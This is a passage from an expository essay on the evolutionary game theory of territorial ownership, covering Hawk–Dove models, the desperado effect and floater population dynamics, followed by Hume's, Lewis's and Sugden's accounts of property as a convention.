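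In Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis, the reverse rule could also be stable if the animal that was supposed to win threatened to persist long enough. But when everyone follows a rule, no animal has to carry out the threat, so natural selection has no effect on how long animals would persist. Parker and Rubenstein considered what happens if an animal occasionally fights when it should retreat, because of a mutation or because it has misjudged its role. Selection then acts on the threats and adjusts them to a level at which only the common-sense rule is stable.

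The example shows roughly why. Suppose the population follows the reverse rule, so that the owner with the 3-minute limit is supposed to win, and it threatens to stay for 5 minutes. An owner that carries out this threat against a stubborn intruder loses 10 in a contest over something worth 6, so owners that give up sooner do better in such contests. But once owners will stay for only 3 minutes, an intruder no longer has a reason to leave, because it loses only 3 by outlasting them and gains something worth 4.

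This explains which rule wins better than the basic model does, but the winner is the animal with the higher ratio, which need not be the owner. Parker and Rubenstein thought animals may still adopt an "owner wins" convention when the two sides are fairly similar, owners tend to have the higher ratio, and an individual can't tell when breaking the rule would benefit it. Selection for better assessment is weak in that situation, because mistakes between similar opponents do little harm. Where contestants learn about each other only by fighting, Parker and Rubenstein expected short contests if fighting does a lot of harm relative to what is at stake, each round reveals a lot, and one side is much stronger.

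### When each side knows only its own stakes

The ratio rule requires animals to estimate what the resource is worth to their opponent, which can be difficult because hunger, for instance, isn't always visible. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found their continuum of equilibria in contests where animals know only their own valuations. They contrasted their results with earlier models in which everyone could see who had more to gain, though not specifically with Parker and Rubenstein's paper.

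Take their example in which valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for owners and intruders alike. An animal with a higher valuation persists for longer. Let x be the valuation of an owner that gives up at a certain moment, and y the valuation of an intruder that gives up at the same moment. Their equations imply that

y/(1 − y) = m · x/(1 − x),

where m can be any positive number and stays the same throughout the contest. Each value of m describes a different equilibrium. If m = 1, owners and intruders behave alike, and whoever values the resource more wins. If m = 9, an owner with a valuation of 0.5 persists as long as an intruder with a valuation of 0.9, and owners win about 82% of contests. If m = 1/9, intruders win 82%.

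Nalebuff and Riley point out that in each of these equilibria, whichever side it favours, an animal would do strictly worse by changing its behaviour, as an ESS requires. The favoured side doesn't win every time, because a disadvantaged animal that values the resource highly enough still mounts a serious challenge.

But they also found that only one equilibrium remains if there is some chance that an animal becomes enraged and never gives in. This is true whether or not owners' and intruders' valuations have the same distribution, and if they do, owners and intruders behave alike. As in Parker and Rubenstein's model, rare animals that refuse to back down can determine how all the others behave. The continuum is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, at least for species in which such rage occurs.

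### Intruders with nothing to lose

So far V and C have been fixed numbers. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that they depend on how the rest of the population behaves, and that this can make respect for ownership unstable.

He measured both V and C in expected future offspring. V is the difference between holding the territory and not holding it. C is the difference between retreating unhurt and losing a fight. Where everyone respects ownership, a new owner is likely to keep its territory for a long time, so V is high. An animal without a territory can breed only if it finds a vacancy. If vacancies are rare, it can expect few offspring even if it retreats unhurt, so C is low.

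For example, suppose an owner can expect ten more offspring. An animal without a territory expects 0.5 offspring if it always retreats, because it has a 5% chance of finding a vacancy, and 5 if it fights an evenly matched owner to the death. V is then 9.5 and C is 0.5, so the condition for Bourgeois to be stable, V less than C, is far from met.

The same arithmetic shows when Bourgeois is stable if equals fight and the loser dies. Let W be an owner's expected number of offspring and F the expected number for a landless animal that keeps waiting. Winning the territory gains an animal V = W − F, and dying loses it C = F. Bourgeois is stable only if V is less than C, which means F must be more than half of W. If losers sometimes survive and breed later, C is lower and F must be even higher.

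Respect for ownership thus weakens the conditions that support it. Where territories change hands often, winning one is worth less, and an animal that dies fighting loses a reasonable chance of holding a territory later. If an owner there could expect 6 offspring and a landless animal 4, an intruder could expect only 3 from an evenly matched fight to the death, so it would do better to wait.

Grafen's argument assumes that territories last for some time, that animals need one to breed, and that vacancies are rare. He noted that small departures from these conditions make only a small difference. Under these conditions, a modest difference in strength doesn't produce respect for ownership either. In the example, an intruder with only a 10% chance of winning expects 1 offspring from a fight, twice what it expects from waiting. Owners can't deter such an intruder by showing that they would probably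 win, so they have to fight.

This is a serious problem for the idea that intruders retreat because owners are stronger, but not for the idea that stronger owners win fights. Grafen concluded that owners who win real fights presumably win because they fight well.

Some animals fight as though they had almost nothing to lose. Leimar and McNamara give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps fight inside the fig where they emerge, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge with them. According to *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, fatal fighting can arise if the value of the future divided by the value of the present contest is less than 1 − r, where r is the contestants' relatedness. For unrelated animals, r is 0, so the contest only has to be worth more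 than the future, which is the same comparison as V greater than C. For full siblings, r is typically one half, so the contest has to be worth more than twice as much as the future.

### Rules that create permanent losers

Grafen called an asymmetry "divisive" if respecting it would make some animals lose every contest from some point in their lives onward. Such animals have no reason to respect the rule, and he called the resulting breakdown the desperado effect. Ownership of a long-term territory is divisive, and adult size can be too. If the larger animal always won and only winners bred, the smallest adult would never breed by retreating, so it might as well fight.

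A rule that favours the older animal avoids this problem. A young animal loses today, but if it survives it will later be older than many of its rivals. By fighting now, it risks the offspring it could have had then. A rule that favours the younger animal doesn't work, because an old animal will lose to more and more rivals for the rest of its life and has no reason to avoid a fight.

When age settles contests, therefore, one of two opposite rules is stable and the other isn't, even if age doesn't affect fighting ability. The same reasoning seems to count against Bourgeois more than Anti-Bourgeois. If owners always gave way, any animal without a territory could get one by finding an owner, so no animal would be shut out permanently. The desperado effect gives intruders a reason to attack, which makes it harder to see why the common rule in nature favours owners.

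### Where Bourgeois can survive

Grafen thought Bourgeois could still be stable in contests that don't matter much to the animals. His example was the speckled wood butterfly, whose males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may vanish within two hours, and new ones keep appearing, so who holds one now has little bearing on who will hold one later. Some mating probably also happens elsewhere. Maynard Smith had given the example of male lions that respect each other's possession of a female in heat. Females are extremely important to a male lion, but a single contest decides access to only one.

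For long-term territories, Grafen distinguished respect for ownership from respect for owners. Intruders may leave because the occupants are dangerous, and much of what looks like deference may come from animals looking for a vacancy or a weak opponent. The Bourgeois strategy can't explain the outcome of real fights, because if every animal followed it, fights would happen only by accident. It also predicts no fighting costs, whereas Grafen expected costs roughly in proportion to the number of animals without territories.

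Kokko and colleagues later objected that desperation increases the difference between having a territory and not having one for both sides, so it doesn't by itself make intruders more aggressive than owners. In the example above, an owner that leaves becomes a landless animal with 0.5 expected offspring, while one that stays and fights an equal has 5. The intruder faces the same choice. Grafen had already written that the conditions for fighting apply equally to owners.

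The objection doesn't refute his case against Bourgeois, but it implies that desperation would make every animal fight, so owners would win only half of the fights unless they were stronger. It also shows that the example assumes a 5% chance of finding a vacancy without considering how fighting would change that chance. If everyone fought to the death, there would soon be fewer animals looking for territories, and waiting would become a better option.

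## The view that births, deaths and vacancies favour owners

Grafen argued that V and C depend on how everyone else in the population behaves. The chance of finding a vacancy does too, because fights kill some of the competitors for it.

The earlier example assumed a fixed expectation of ten offspring for an owner and 0.5 for a landless animal that waited. Those numbers couldn't last in a population where everyone waits. If every animal starts life without a territory and leaves only 0.5 offspring on average, fewer and fewer animals will compete for each vacancy, until a newborn can expect to leave exactly one.

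Eshel, who devised the thumb-length rule, and his co-author Sansone took up Grafen's argument in 1995. They agreed that a territory must lose value when challenges are frequent, but thought fights would make owners and intruders swap places in a way that kept the roles interchangeable, so Anti-Bourgeois could still prevail. Kokko and colleagues disagreed. In their model, births, deaths and vacancies affect owners and floaters differently. Floaters are adults without a territory that look for a vacancy or an owner to displace.

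### Owners, floaters and the number of each

Only owners breed, and the unit of time is how long an owner takes to produce one offspring. Newborns start as floaters. Owners die from causes other than fighting at a rate a, and floaters at a rate b. When an owner dies this way, the nearest floater takes over its territory. Each floater visits r occupied territories per unit of time and always meets the owner.

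When an owner and a floater meet, the owner plays Hawk with probability x and the floater with probability y. One of them then gets the territory under the usual Hawk–Dove rules for evenly matched animals. The loser of a fight dies with probability d and otherwise leaves as a floater.

Let n be the number of floaters per owner. An owner then receives nr visits per unit of time. A visit leads to a fight with probability xy, and the owner loses half of the fights, so the total death rates are:

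- for owners, a + xynrd/2
- for floaters, b + xyrd/2

Births add one floater per owner in each unit of time. A floater's death removes one, and so does an owner's death, because a floater takes the owner's place. (If an owner loses a fight and survives, it swaps places with the winner and n doesn't change.) Setting the gains equal to the losses gives

n = (1 − a)/(b + xyrd).

Suppose r = 10 and a, b and d are all 0.5. If owners and floaters always fight, n = 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or about 0.09, which is one floater for every eleven owners. Floaters then die at a rate of 3 per unit of time, six times their background rate. If floaters never challenge, there is one floater per owner.

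### Why floaters challenge only some of the time

Each floater finds vacancies at a rate v = a/n. Only background deaths create vacancies, because when an owner dies in a fight, its killer takes the territory.

A floater that waits gains territories at rate v and dies at rate b, so waiting yields v/b territories per death. Attacking an owner that always fights back wins a territory half the time and kills the floater with probability d/2, which yields 1/d territories per death. Floaters should therefore challenge if 1/d is greater than v/b, and wait if it is smaller.

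With the numbers above, fighting always yields two territories per death, but the yield from waiting depends on what the other floaters do. The table assumes that owners always defend, and its last three rows count expected future offspring.

| How often floaters challenge | Never | 10% of encounters | Always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Floaters per owner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Vacancies found per floater per unit of time | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
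| Typical owner | 2 | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| Floater that always waits | 1 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Floater that always challenges | 1.29 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody else challenges, a floater does better by challenging, and if everybody else does, it does better by waiting. The two are equally good when floaters challenge in 10% of encounters. In general, the balance is at

y = b[1 − (1 + d)a]/(ard²),

provided that this is between 0 and 1. Owners always defend there, and intruders challenge only some of the time, which is what partial respect means.

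Partial respect can be stable despite Selten's theorem that neither role can randomise in a stable state, because his proof assumes fixed payoffs. Here, the payoffs depend on how often floaters challenge. Floaters that challenge too often do worse, even though they never fight each other, because their challenges make territories less valuable to win and vacancies easier to find.

### Why owners don't hold back in the same way

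For owners, more fighting makes a territory more worth defending. If other owners start to fight back, floaters die more often, intrusions become rarer, and an owner can expect to keep its territory for longer.

Suppose floaters always challenge and fights kill only 10% of losers, with the other numbers as before. An owner that leaves can expect 1 future offspring, whatever the other owners do. An owner that fights an intruder can expect 0.97 if the other owners give way and 1.03 if they fight. An owner should therefore do what most owners do. Kokko and colleagues proved that owners never settle on a mixture of defending and yielding in this model, whatever the death rates.

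This result depends on floaters trying to evict the owner. *Facing the crowd* instead models floaters that join the owner as subordinates, and finds that owners put less effort into defence as floaters become more numerous. It measures how hard the owner fights, while Kokko and colleagues looked at whether a conflict occurs. Still, when floaters are numerous, an owner has more reason to keep fighting if giving in means losing its whole territory than if it means sharing it.

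### The possible stable states

There are four:

- **No respect.** Owners and floaters always fight. This is stable when floaters die young, owners live long, floaters rarely come across territories, or fights are seldom fatal.
- **Complete respect.** Owners always defend and floaters never challenge. This is stable if a is greater than 1/(1 + d).
- **Partial respect.** Owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge. Challenges are rarer when fights are more dangerous, when floaters come across more territories, and when owners have a higher background death rate.
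- **Anti-Bourgeois.** Owners always give way and floaters always attack. This is favoured by high background mortality among owners, low mortality among floaters, frequent visits and dangerous fights.

A population in which neither side attacks is never stable, because a floater can take territories from unresisting owners at no risk.

When nobody challenges, the fraction of floaters that eventually get a territory by waiting equals a. Complete respect requires this fraction to be more than half, even if losing a fight is always fatal. This matches Grafen's condition that waiting must be worth more than half as much as owning, except that the value of waiting now follows from the births and deaths. If losers sometimes survive, the fraction must be even larger. Complete respect is therefore unlikely in species where most animals never get a territory, though partial respect can still be stable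 there.

Anti-Bourgeois can be stable because an owner that leaves soon finds another territory. In the example with d = 0.5, when all owners give way, intruders take over each territory about ten times per unit of time. An owner can therefore expect only slightly more future offspring than a floater (1.05 compared with 1), and fighting back would reduce the owner's expectation to 0.77. In the model, the only harm from moving is the loss of offspring that animals would have produced if they hadn't been without a territory.

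### What happens if everyone fights at first

Modellers have usually made Bourgeois more likely than Anti-Bourgeois by assuming a difference between owners and intruders. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* gives the examples of different valuations of the property and an endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for giving something up than one would pay to get it. Kokko and colleagues wanted to see whether population dynamics could make Bourgeois more likely without such an assumption.

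They thought that respect for ownership most likely evolved from a state in which every resource was contested, so they started 1,000 imaginary populations from universal fighting. For each population, they randomly drew the background death rates of owners and floaters and the risk of dying in a fight from between 0 and 1, and the rate of visits from between 0 and 10. Universal fighting persisted in 398 populations, while 592 reached complete or partial respect and 10 reached Anti-Bourgeois. In those ten, owners' background death rate was on average 44 times that of floaters, which seems very unlikely in nature.

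These counts suggest that nearly all populations that leave universal fighting should end up favouring owners. They don't show how common respect should be among real species, because real death rates aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The next step was to let some animals be born strong and others weak. Animals knew whether they were owners or floaters, but not how strong they or their opponents were. In one example without differences in strength, intruders challenged in about 40% of encounters. When half of the newborns were strong and a strong animal always beat a weak one, challenges fell to about 23%. In the second case, strong animals made up 94% of owners but only 48% of floaters, so a floater picked at random would win 27% of its fights against owners.

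Differences in strength could also make intruders respect ownership some of the time when they would otherwise always fight, though the effect was sometimes small. In one case where losers had a 35% risk of death, intruders still challenged 78% of the time, even when the stronger animal was certain to win. Kokko and colleagues concluded that differences in strength reinforce a convention that births, deaths and vacancies can produce on their own.

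### How much depends on the starting point

Anti-Bourgeois is stable in every population where complete or partial respect is stable, and in some where neither is, so the model doesn't eliminate it. It was rare in the 1,000 runs because of the runs' starting points and which side became cautious first.

In the example with d = 0.5, when everyone fights, owners and floaters alike can expect 0.89 future offspring by fighting and 1 by leaving. If floaters become cautious faster, owners do better to keep fighting, and the population evolves towards partial respect. If owners become cautious faster, it evolves towards Anti-Bourgeois.

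In Kokko and colleagues' equations, how fast each behaviour evolves depends on how strongly selection acts on a single animal in that role. With eleven owners for every floater, a floater has eleven times as many encounters as an owner, so floaters become cautious eleven times as fast as owners do. But there are eleven times as many owners. Adding up selection over all the animals in each role, which is the usual method for a population divided into classes, makes the two speeds equal when every animal fights. The population then starts out balanced between the two rules, much as Eshel and Sansone would have expected.

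The split of 592 to 10 therefore probably overstates how strongly births, deaths and vacancies favour owners, and differences in strength may matter more than Kokko and colleagues thought. Once strong animals have become owners by winning fights, a typical floater is less likely to win a fight than a typical owner, so it has more reason to become cautious. That could be enough to tip a balanced population towards respecting ownership.

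Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, simulated a similar population in which animals inherit one of the four pure strategies: Hawk, Dove, Bourgeois or Anti-Bourgeois. Intruders inspect nest sites at random, settle in empty ones and play the Hawk–Dove game for occupied ones. When only Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois were present, whichever made up more than half of the population won, as in the basic model.

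But adding Hawks or Doves let Bourgeois win from more starting points in this model, although it doesn't affect which rule wins in the basic one. The difference presumably arises because births, deaths and changes of role no longer affect the two rules equally. A population that begins with universal fighting contains many Hawks, so this result supports Kokko and colleagues' conclusion. However, it comes from simulations, and Argasinski and Rudnicki left a full analysis for later.

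### Other routes to partial respect

Partial respect for ownership can arise when most intruders never challenge an owner and a few always do. This happened in one of Argasinski and Rudnicki's simulations, where the four strategies started out equally common and the population settled into a mixture of many Bourgeois animals and a few Hawks. An observer who recorded only how often owners faced challenges couldn't tell this population from one in which every intruder challenged occasionally.

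In *Respect for property rights*, Morris and MacEachern (2013) also found that challengers and respecters often coexist. They simulated animals choosing between a better and a worse habitat. Challengers contested good territories and defended their own, while respecters looked only for unoccupied space and gave up their territory when challenged. After one type had occupied the habitats alone for 1,000 generations, a single individual of the other type tried to invade, followed if necessary by groups of two, four and eight.

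The respecters did better overall, especially when they were the established type or when defence reduced the defender's fitness. But they play Dove in both roles, so they aren't Bourgeois. The simulations show that animals can do well by leaving others' territories alone, but not why owners would defend their own.

The length of contests can also matter, because an animal in a long contest misses other opportunities. Cressman and Křivan (2019), in *Bimatrix games that include interaction times alter the evolutionary outcome*, therefore measured success by payoff per unit of time. They found that the only stable outcome can be Bourgeois, Anti-Bourgeois, or a state in which both sides play Dove.

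Suppose V = 4 and C = 10, and that two Doves settle a contest in one minute and two Hawks in three. An attacking owner drives off a yielding intruder in one minute, but an attacking intruder needs three minutes to drive out a yielding owner. An intruder that meets a yielding owner gains 4/3 per minute by attacking and 2 per minute by displaying, so Anti-Bourgeois isn't stable and Bourgeois is. If the times for driving out owners and intruders were swapped, only Anti-Bourgeois would be stable. Contest times can therefore make only one of the two rules stable, but one would have to measure them to know which.

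### When intruders know which owners attack

In all these models, an owner's readiness to fight doesn't affect whether a particular intruder comes back. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) studies what happens if intruders can learn which owners are aggressive. Its intruders steal some of the resources in a territory rather than trying to take it over, and the owner can either attack them or let them steal.

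Suppose a theft reduces the owner's fitness by T if it does nothing and by S if it attacks, and attacking reduces its fitness by a further C. If intruders treat all owners alike, attacking is worthwhile only when the loss it prevents, T − S, is greater than C, so an attack that prevents no loss is never worthwhile.

Suppose a thief takes 2 whether or not the owner attacks, and an owner that attacks loses 1 more. An owner that never attacks then loses 2 per theft, and one that always attacks loses 3. If intruders have learned to steal from the peaceful owner on 90% of their visits and from the aggressive one on only 10%, the peaceful owner loses an average of 1.8 per visit and the aggressive owner 0.3. Attacking works as a punishment because it makes future thefts less likely, even though it recovers nothing.

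If owners vary enough in aggressiveness for any reason, such as mutation, age or condition, intruders will evolve to notice the differences. An intruder that avoids aggressive owners gets into fewer harmful fights. Once intruders are cautious, owners benefit more from being aggressive, and the two traits can evolve together.

Hinsch and Komdeur tested this in simulations with 500 territory owners and 500 floaters. Each floater could visit 20 territories and remembered how often it had been attacked in each. It could also look for food in an unclaimed area, where it competed with other floaters. At first, owners didn't defend their territories and floaters weren't cautious. The simulations ran for 20,000 generations.

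Defence evolved only if fights did very little harm when floaters couldn't adjust their behaviour to individual owners, even though defence prevented theft effectively. If floaters could adjust, high levels of defence and low levels of theft evolved even when fights did a lot of harm, and in some simulations even when attacks prevented no theft.

Ownership didn't become established if defence greatly reduced owners' fitness and attending to differences between owners reduced floaters' fitness. Under the same conditions, it did become established if 10% of the population were tough animals that lost only a fifth as much fitness as usual from fighting. These animals could attack more often as owners, which gave floaters more reason to be cautious with everyone. Letting floaters compare two territories before deciding where to steal had a similar effect.

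This mechanism requires intruders to learn about individual owners, through repeated meetings or in some other way, and to remember what they learn. Hinsch and Komdeur think that many species can do this. They apply the model to resources that animals can share, such as a carcass or the food within a territory, not to takeovers of whole territories. Since a thief never becomes the owner, Anti-Bourgeois isn't a possible outcome. The model can explain how owners deter theft they can't physically prevent, but it assumes that the animal in possession is the one that defends.

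## Hume's view that property is a convention, and its game-theoretic versions

The animals in these models respect an owner that is present and ready to fight. People also respect ownership when the owner is absent, leaving alone a parked bicycle or a field in winter. The Scottish philosopher David Hume offered an explanation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), more than two centuries before the Hawk–Dove game. He argued that property rests on a convention, which each person follows because doing so benefits them if others follow it too.

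### Why people would leave each other's things alone

Hume begins *Of the origin of justice and property* with the weakness of a person living alone, who has to do every kind of work himself and can be ruined by one piece of bad luck. People who live together are stronger, more skilled and safer, but they can take each other's things.

Hume distinguishes three kinds of goods. Nobody can take away another person's peace of mind. An attacker can injure someone's body but gains no use of it. Only external possessions can pass from one person to another without losing their value, and there aren't enough of them to satisfy everyone.

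Hume thought that people were generous, but mainly to their family and friends. He pointed out that most heads of households spend most of their money on their wives and children. This generosity doesn't protect strangers, since a man may take a neighbour's grain for his children as readily as for himself. People come into conflict over possessions because their generosity is limited and because goods are scarce and easily moved. If either condition changed enough, property would have no use. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and Hume thought that affection also made property unnecessary between married couples, who stop distinguishing mine from yours.

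The remedy is for everyone to let others keep what they have. Each person sees that he gains by leaving another's goods alone, provided the other does the same, and each lets the other know it. Hume calls this a convention and says it is not a promise. He thinks promises are themselves conventions, so they can't explain how conventions begin. In his example, two men row a boat, each pulling his oar because the other is pulling his, though neither has promised anything. The rule about possessions arises more slowly, as people repeatedly suffer the consequences of breaking it and become more confident that others will follow it. Hume thought languages and money developed in the same way.

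For Hume, a person's property is whatever goods the rules of his society secure to him, so he considered it a fallacy to explain those rules by an earlier right to property. Before such rules existed, there was no property to violate, but he didn't believe people had ever lived like that for long, because every parent has to make some rule of this kind to keep the peace among children.

The argument has a gap, which Hume partly saw. A single honest act can do harm, as when someone returns a fortune to a miser. Hume answers that the practice as a whole benefits everyone, because society would fall apart without it. But society won't fall apart if one person keeps one fortune, so this answer doesn't give that person a reason to return it. Hume admits that people in a large society easily lose sight of their interest in the rule. To explain why they still follow it, he relies on their disapproval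 of injustice by others, which they come to apply to themselves, and on upbringing and the wish for a good reputation.

### The rules for who owns what

"Leave possessions alone" doesn't tell anyone which possessions are whose. One might give each thing to the person who could make the best use of it. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, rejects this because several people may be equally suited to a thing and each will judge in his own favour. A rule meant to end quarrels would start new ones. He lists five rules that don't depend on anyone's merits:

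- **Present possession.** When a society first forms, people keep what they already have.
- **Occupation.** After that, a thing without an owner belongs to whoever first takes possession of it.
- **Prescription.** If nobody can establish who came first, long possession gives a title.
- **Accession.** The owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected to it and less important, such as the fruit of a garden or the calves of a herd.
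- **Succession.** When an owner dies, the children inherit.

Present possession can't remain the rule once society exists, because a thief would own the goods as soon as he had them, and nobody could demand them back. The Bourgeois strategy also treats the thief as the owner, since the "owner" in the Hawk–Dove game is whoever is in possession. Hume's other rules give a person a claim to things that someone else may be holding.

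Why these rules and not others? Hume suspected that the imagination mostly selects them. When two things are already connected in our minds, we like to add a further connection, and ownership is a connection between a person and an object. Suppose that a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over three bottles of wine, one of Rhenish, one of Burgundy and one of port. An umpire who wanted to seem impartial would give each man the wine of his own country. (Port is Portuguese, but Hume's point survives.)

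Hume admitted that most of the rules also serve the public interest, and left readers to choose between the two explanations. Some of his cases fit both. A hunter who has chased a hare to exhaustion thinks it unjust if another man rushes in and seizes it, whereas someone reaching for an apple can't complain if a quicker person picks it. Hume's explanation is that the hare is lying still because of the hunter's efforts, which connects the two of them in our minds. But the rule also serves the public interest, since few people would chase hares if bystanders could take them. His example of someone who dies without children, and whose money came partly from his father and partly from his mother, is better evidence for the role of the imagination. People find it natural to return each part to the family it came from, although the public has no stake in this.

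### The race for the deserted city

Hume's most detailed case comes from earlier writers on natural law. Two groups of Greek colonists heard that a nearby city stood empty, and each sent a messenger to find out. The messengers learned that the report was true and began to race, each intending to claim the city for his own colony. One realised he would lose, so he threw his spear, which stuck in the city gate before the other man arrived. The question is which colony owned the city.

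The rule of occupation favours the first possessor, but neither man had taken possession in the ordinary sense. Touching a city's gate or putting a spear in it doesn't give a man control of the city. It only connects him with the city in people's minds. Hume notes that the messengers were acting as deputies, and that the same acts by ordinary colonists would have meant little for their colonies. The messengers made for the gate instead of a stretch of wall because the gate is the most conspicuous part and can stand for the whole city. A spear in the gate connects a man with the city as obviously as a hand on it, though perhaps not as strongly. Hume concluded that nobody could decide the dispute, because it depends entirely on the imagination, which has no precise standard.

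In the Hawk–Dove game, both colonies can regard themselves as the owner. If V = 4 and C = 10 and both fight as owners do under the Bourgeois rule, each loses 3 on average, much as Gilbert's two butterflies fought over the hilltop that each had occupied. The colonies would avoid the fight if both followed the same rule, either "first to touch it" or "first to leave a mark on it". Hume leaves this kind of problem to the law, which is meant to settle what the imagination leaves open. Roman jurists, for instance, disagreed about who owns a cup that one man makes from another's metal. Hume thought it ingenious to give the cup to the metal's owner, because it can be melted down again, but to give a ship to its builder rather than the wood's owner, because it can't be turned back into the original wood.

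### Lewis's definition of a convention

The philosopher David Lewis restated Hume's idea in the language of game theory in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account, with the work that followed it, as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. In a situation that keeps recurring, a regularity in people's behaviour is a convention if:

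- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer everyone to follow under the same proviso.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

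One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, each found the line busy, and if both waited, they stayed disconnected. The convention was that the original caller called back. Having the other person call back would have worked too. Lewis's last condition requires such an alternative, but Hume's definition doesn't mention one.

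Lewis also explained how experience can maintain a convention. No two situations are exactly alike, so to repeat what worked before, a person has to see the new situation as similar to some earlier ones, and there are countless ways to do that. Lewis argued that people find the same few similarities natural and ignore the rest. An option that stands out in this way is salient. Salience plays much the same role in his theory as the imagination does in Hume's, except that his theory also requires people to expect one another to notice the same things.

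However, respect for possession doesn't meet Lewis's definition. With V = 4 and C = 10, an intruder who follows the rule gets 0 when the owner is ready to fight, but would get 2 on average if the owner broke the rule and only displayed. The intruder would therefore prefer the owner not to conform, so the third condition fails. Sugden and others conclude that Lewis's definition is too narrow.

Hume's rowers fit it much better. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) treat the boat as a game with two stable outcomes. If both men are rowing, neither gains by stopping, and if both are sitting, neither gains by rowing alone. Each rower wants the other to row, whereas an owner and an intruder each want the same thing for themselves. Hume's best-known illustration of a convention therefore leaves out the conflict that makes property difficult.

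### Sugden's version

The economist Robert Sugden instead adapted the biologists' theory. In *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), he argued that property rules can arise among self-interested people without a central authority to enforce them. In his version, V is how much a person wants the thing, and C is how much he would mind losing a fight. Both are amounts of utility, a measure of preference, rather than numbers of offspring. Learning replaces natural selection, and a strategy spreads because people find that it works for them. A convention can therefore become established within a lifetime, and neighbouring villages can have different ones.

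This also helps with the gap in Hume's argument. A person who restrains himself to preserve society might reasonably wonder whether one theft would matter. In the Hawk–Dove game, he has a reason to leave a defended thing alone each time, because the owner will fight. But he loses that reason when the owner isn't watching, which is the case where Hume's argument needed more support.

Sugden, in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, uses Lewis's example of telephone calls to show how learning can create a convention. Strangers are repeatedly paired in calls that get cut off, and a pair reconnects only if one person calls back and the other waits. If nobody distinguishes between the caller and the person called, people end up calling back half the time. Suppose people begin to notice the distinction when, by chance, callers are calling back 60% of the time. A person who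 was called then reconnects 60% of the time by waiting and only 40% by calling back, so he learns to wait. As more of the people called learn to wait, callers do better to call back more often. Each change reinforces the other until callers always call back. If chance had initially favored calling back by the person called, the opposite convention would have emerged.

But somebody has to notice the pattern first. Sugden imagines a town where the original caller calls back on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, and the other person calls back on the remaining days. Even if 90% of recent calls had followed this pattern, few residents would spot it or expect it to continue, because the number of possible patterns is enormous. A chance pattern may also disappear before anyone sees it. Sugden therefore thinks that conventions develop from the few differences people already find salient. This is a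 good answer to Eshel's longest-thumb rule, since people in a dispute don't look at whose thumb is longer.

Possession has several advantages as a cue. It connects a person to the disputed object more directly than almost anything else, which was Hume's point about the imagination. Both sides can usually see who has the thing, even if they know nothing else about each other. Sugden contrasts the actual telephone rule with "the newer resident calls back", which would work only if people knew how long everyone had lived in town. And normally only one person holds a thing, whereas several might claim to need or deserve it most.

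A rule also has a head start if people sometimes behave as though it already existed. In Sugden's example, the caller has the other person's number to hand, so callers reconnect more calls than the people they called, even before anyone thinks of a rule. Something similar is probably true of possession, since a person holding an apple will often keep it simply because it is awkward to take.

Conventions can then spread by analogy. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes Sugden's description of a bridge too narrow for two cars. When Sugden first came to it, he expected the closer driver to go first, by analogy with "first come, first served", and he was right. *Possession* (Sugden, 2005) describes how countries had to divide the oil and gas under the North Sea. Many of them could harm one another, so they needed a division that would be generally acceptable. Nobody was holding the seabed,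 so some other prominent connection, such as closeness to a coast, had to take the place of possession. Hume had already observed that bays seem to belong to the owners of the land around them.

Possession may not always be a clear cue to ownership, however. *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases* reports that American adults disagreed about who owned things, and that a sample of 120 overestimated how much others would agree. Some people seemed to go by physical possession and others by what the parties intended. Blazsek and Heintz (2025) also found that people use others' intentions, as well as norms, to judge ownership. These findings fit Hume's view that a first possessor must intend to become the owner. But intentions are harder to observe than physical possession. Possession is probably a reliable cue when two people face each other and one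 is holding the thing, and less reliable when neither is.

### Does possession amount to property?

Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, objects to theories that treat control of a thing as ownership. He argues that possession is a relation between a person and a thing, while property is a relation between people and involves rights that a legal authority recognises and enforces. He criticises the economist Yoram Barzel, among others, for defining property in terms of what people believe they can do with an asset. By that definition, a thief who manages to keep stolen goods acquires a property right in them.

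The difference has practical effects. The owner of a house, unlike someone who only lives in it, can use it as security for a loan, because there is a record of what the house is and who owns it, and because courts will enforce the lender's claim.

Hodgson argues that the dispute is about more than words, because even if economists wrote "possession" wherever he wants it, their theories would still leave out why people obey the law. He cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's survey of several hundred Chicago residents, which found that the expected costs and benefits of breaking the law had relatively little effect on whether people complied. It mattered more whether they thought the law legitimate or moral.

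Hume agrees with Hodgson that mere possession can't be the permanent rule, but his laws of society don't have to come from a state. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) gives an example from a Yorkshire fishing village. After a storm, the first person on a stretch of shore could gather driftwood into piles above the high-tide line. If he put two stones on top of a pile, it was his to collect later, but he lost his claim if he hadn't taken it away after two more high tides.

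The gatherer could go home and still own the wood, so this is property in the sense of a claim that others recognise when the claimant isn't holding the thing. Under Hodgson's narrower definition, it is only a custom. The example shows that people can respect such claims without formal enforcement, but this is easiest in a small village. Hodgson's argument is about large societies, where he thinks customs based on shared understanding can't support complicated systems of law.

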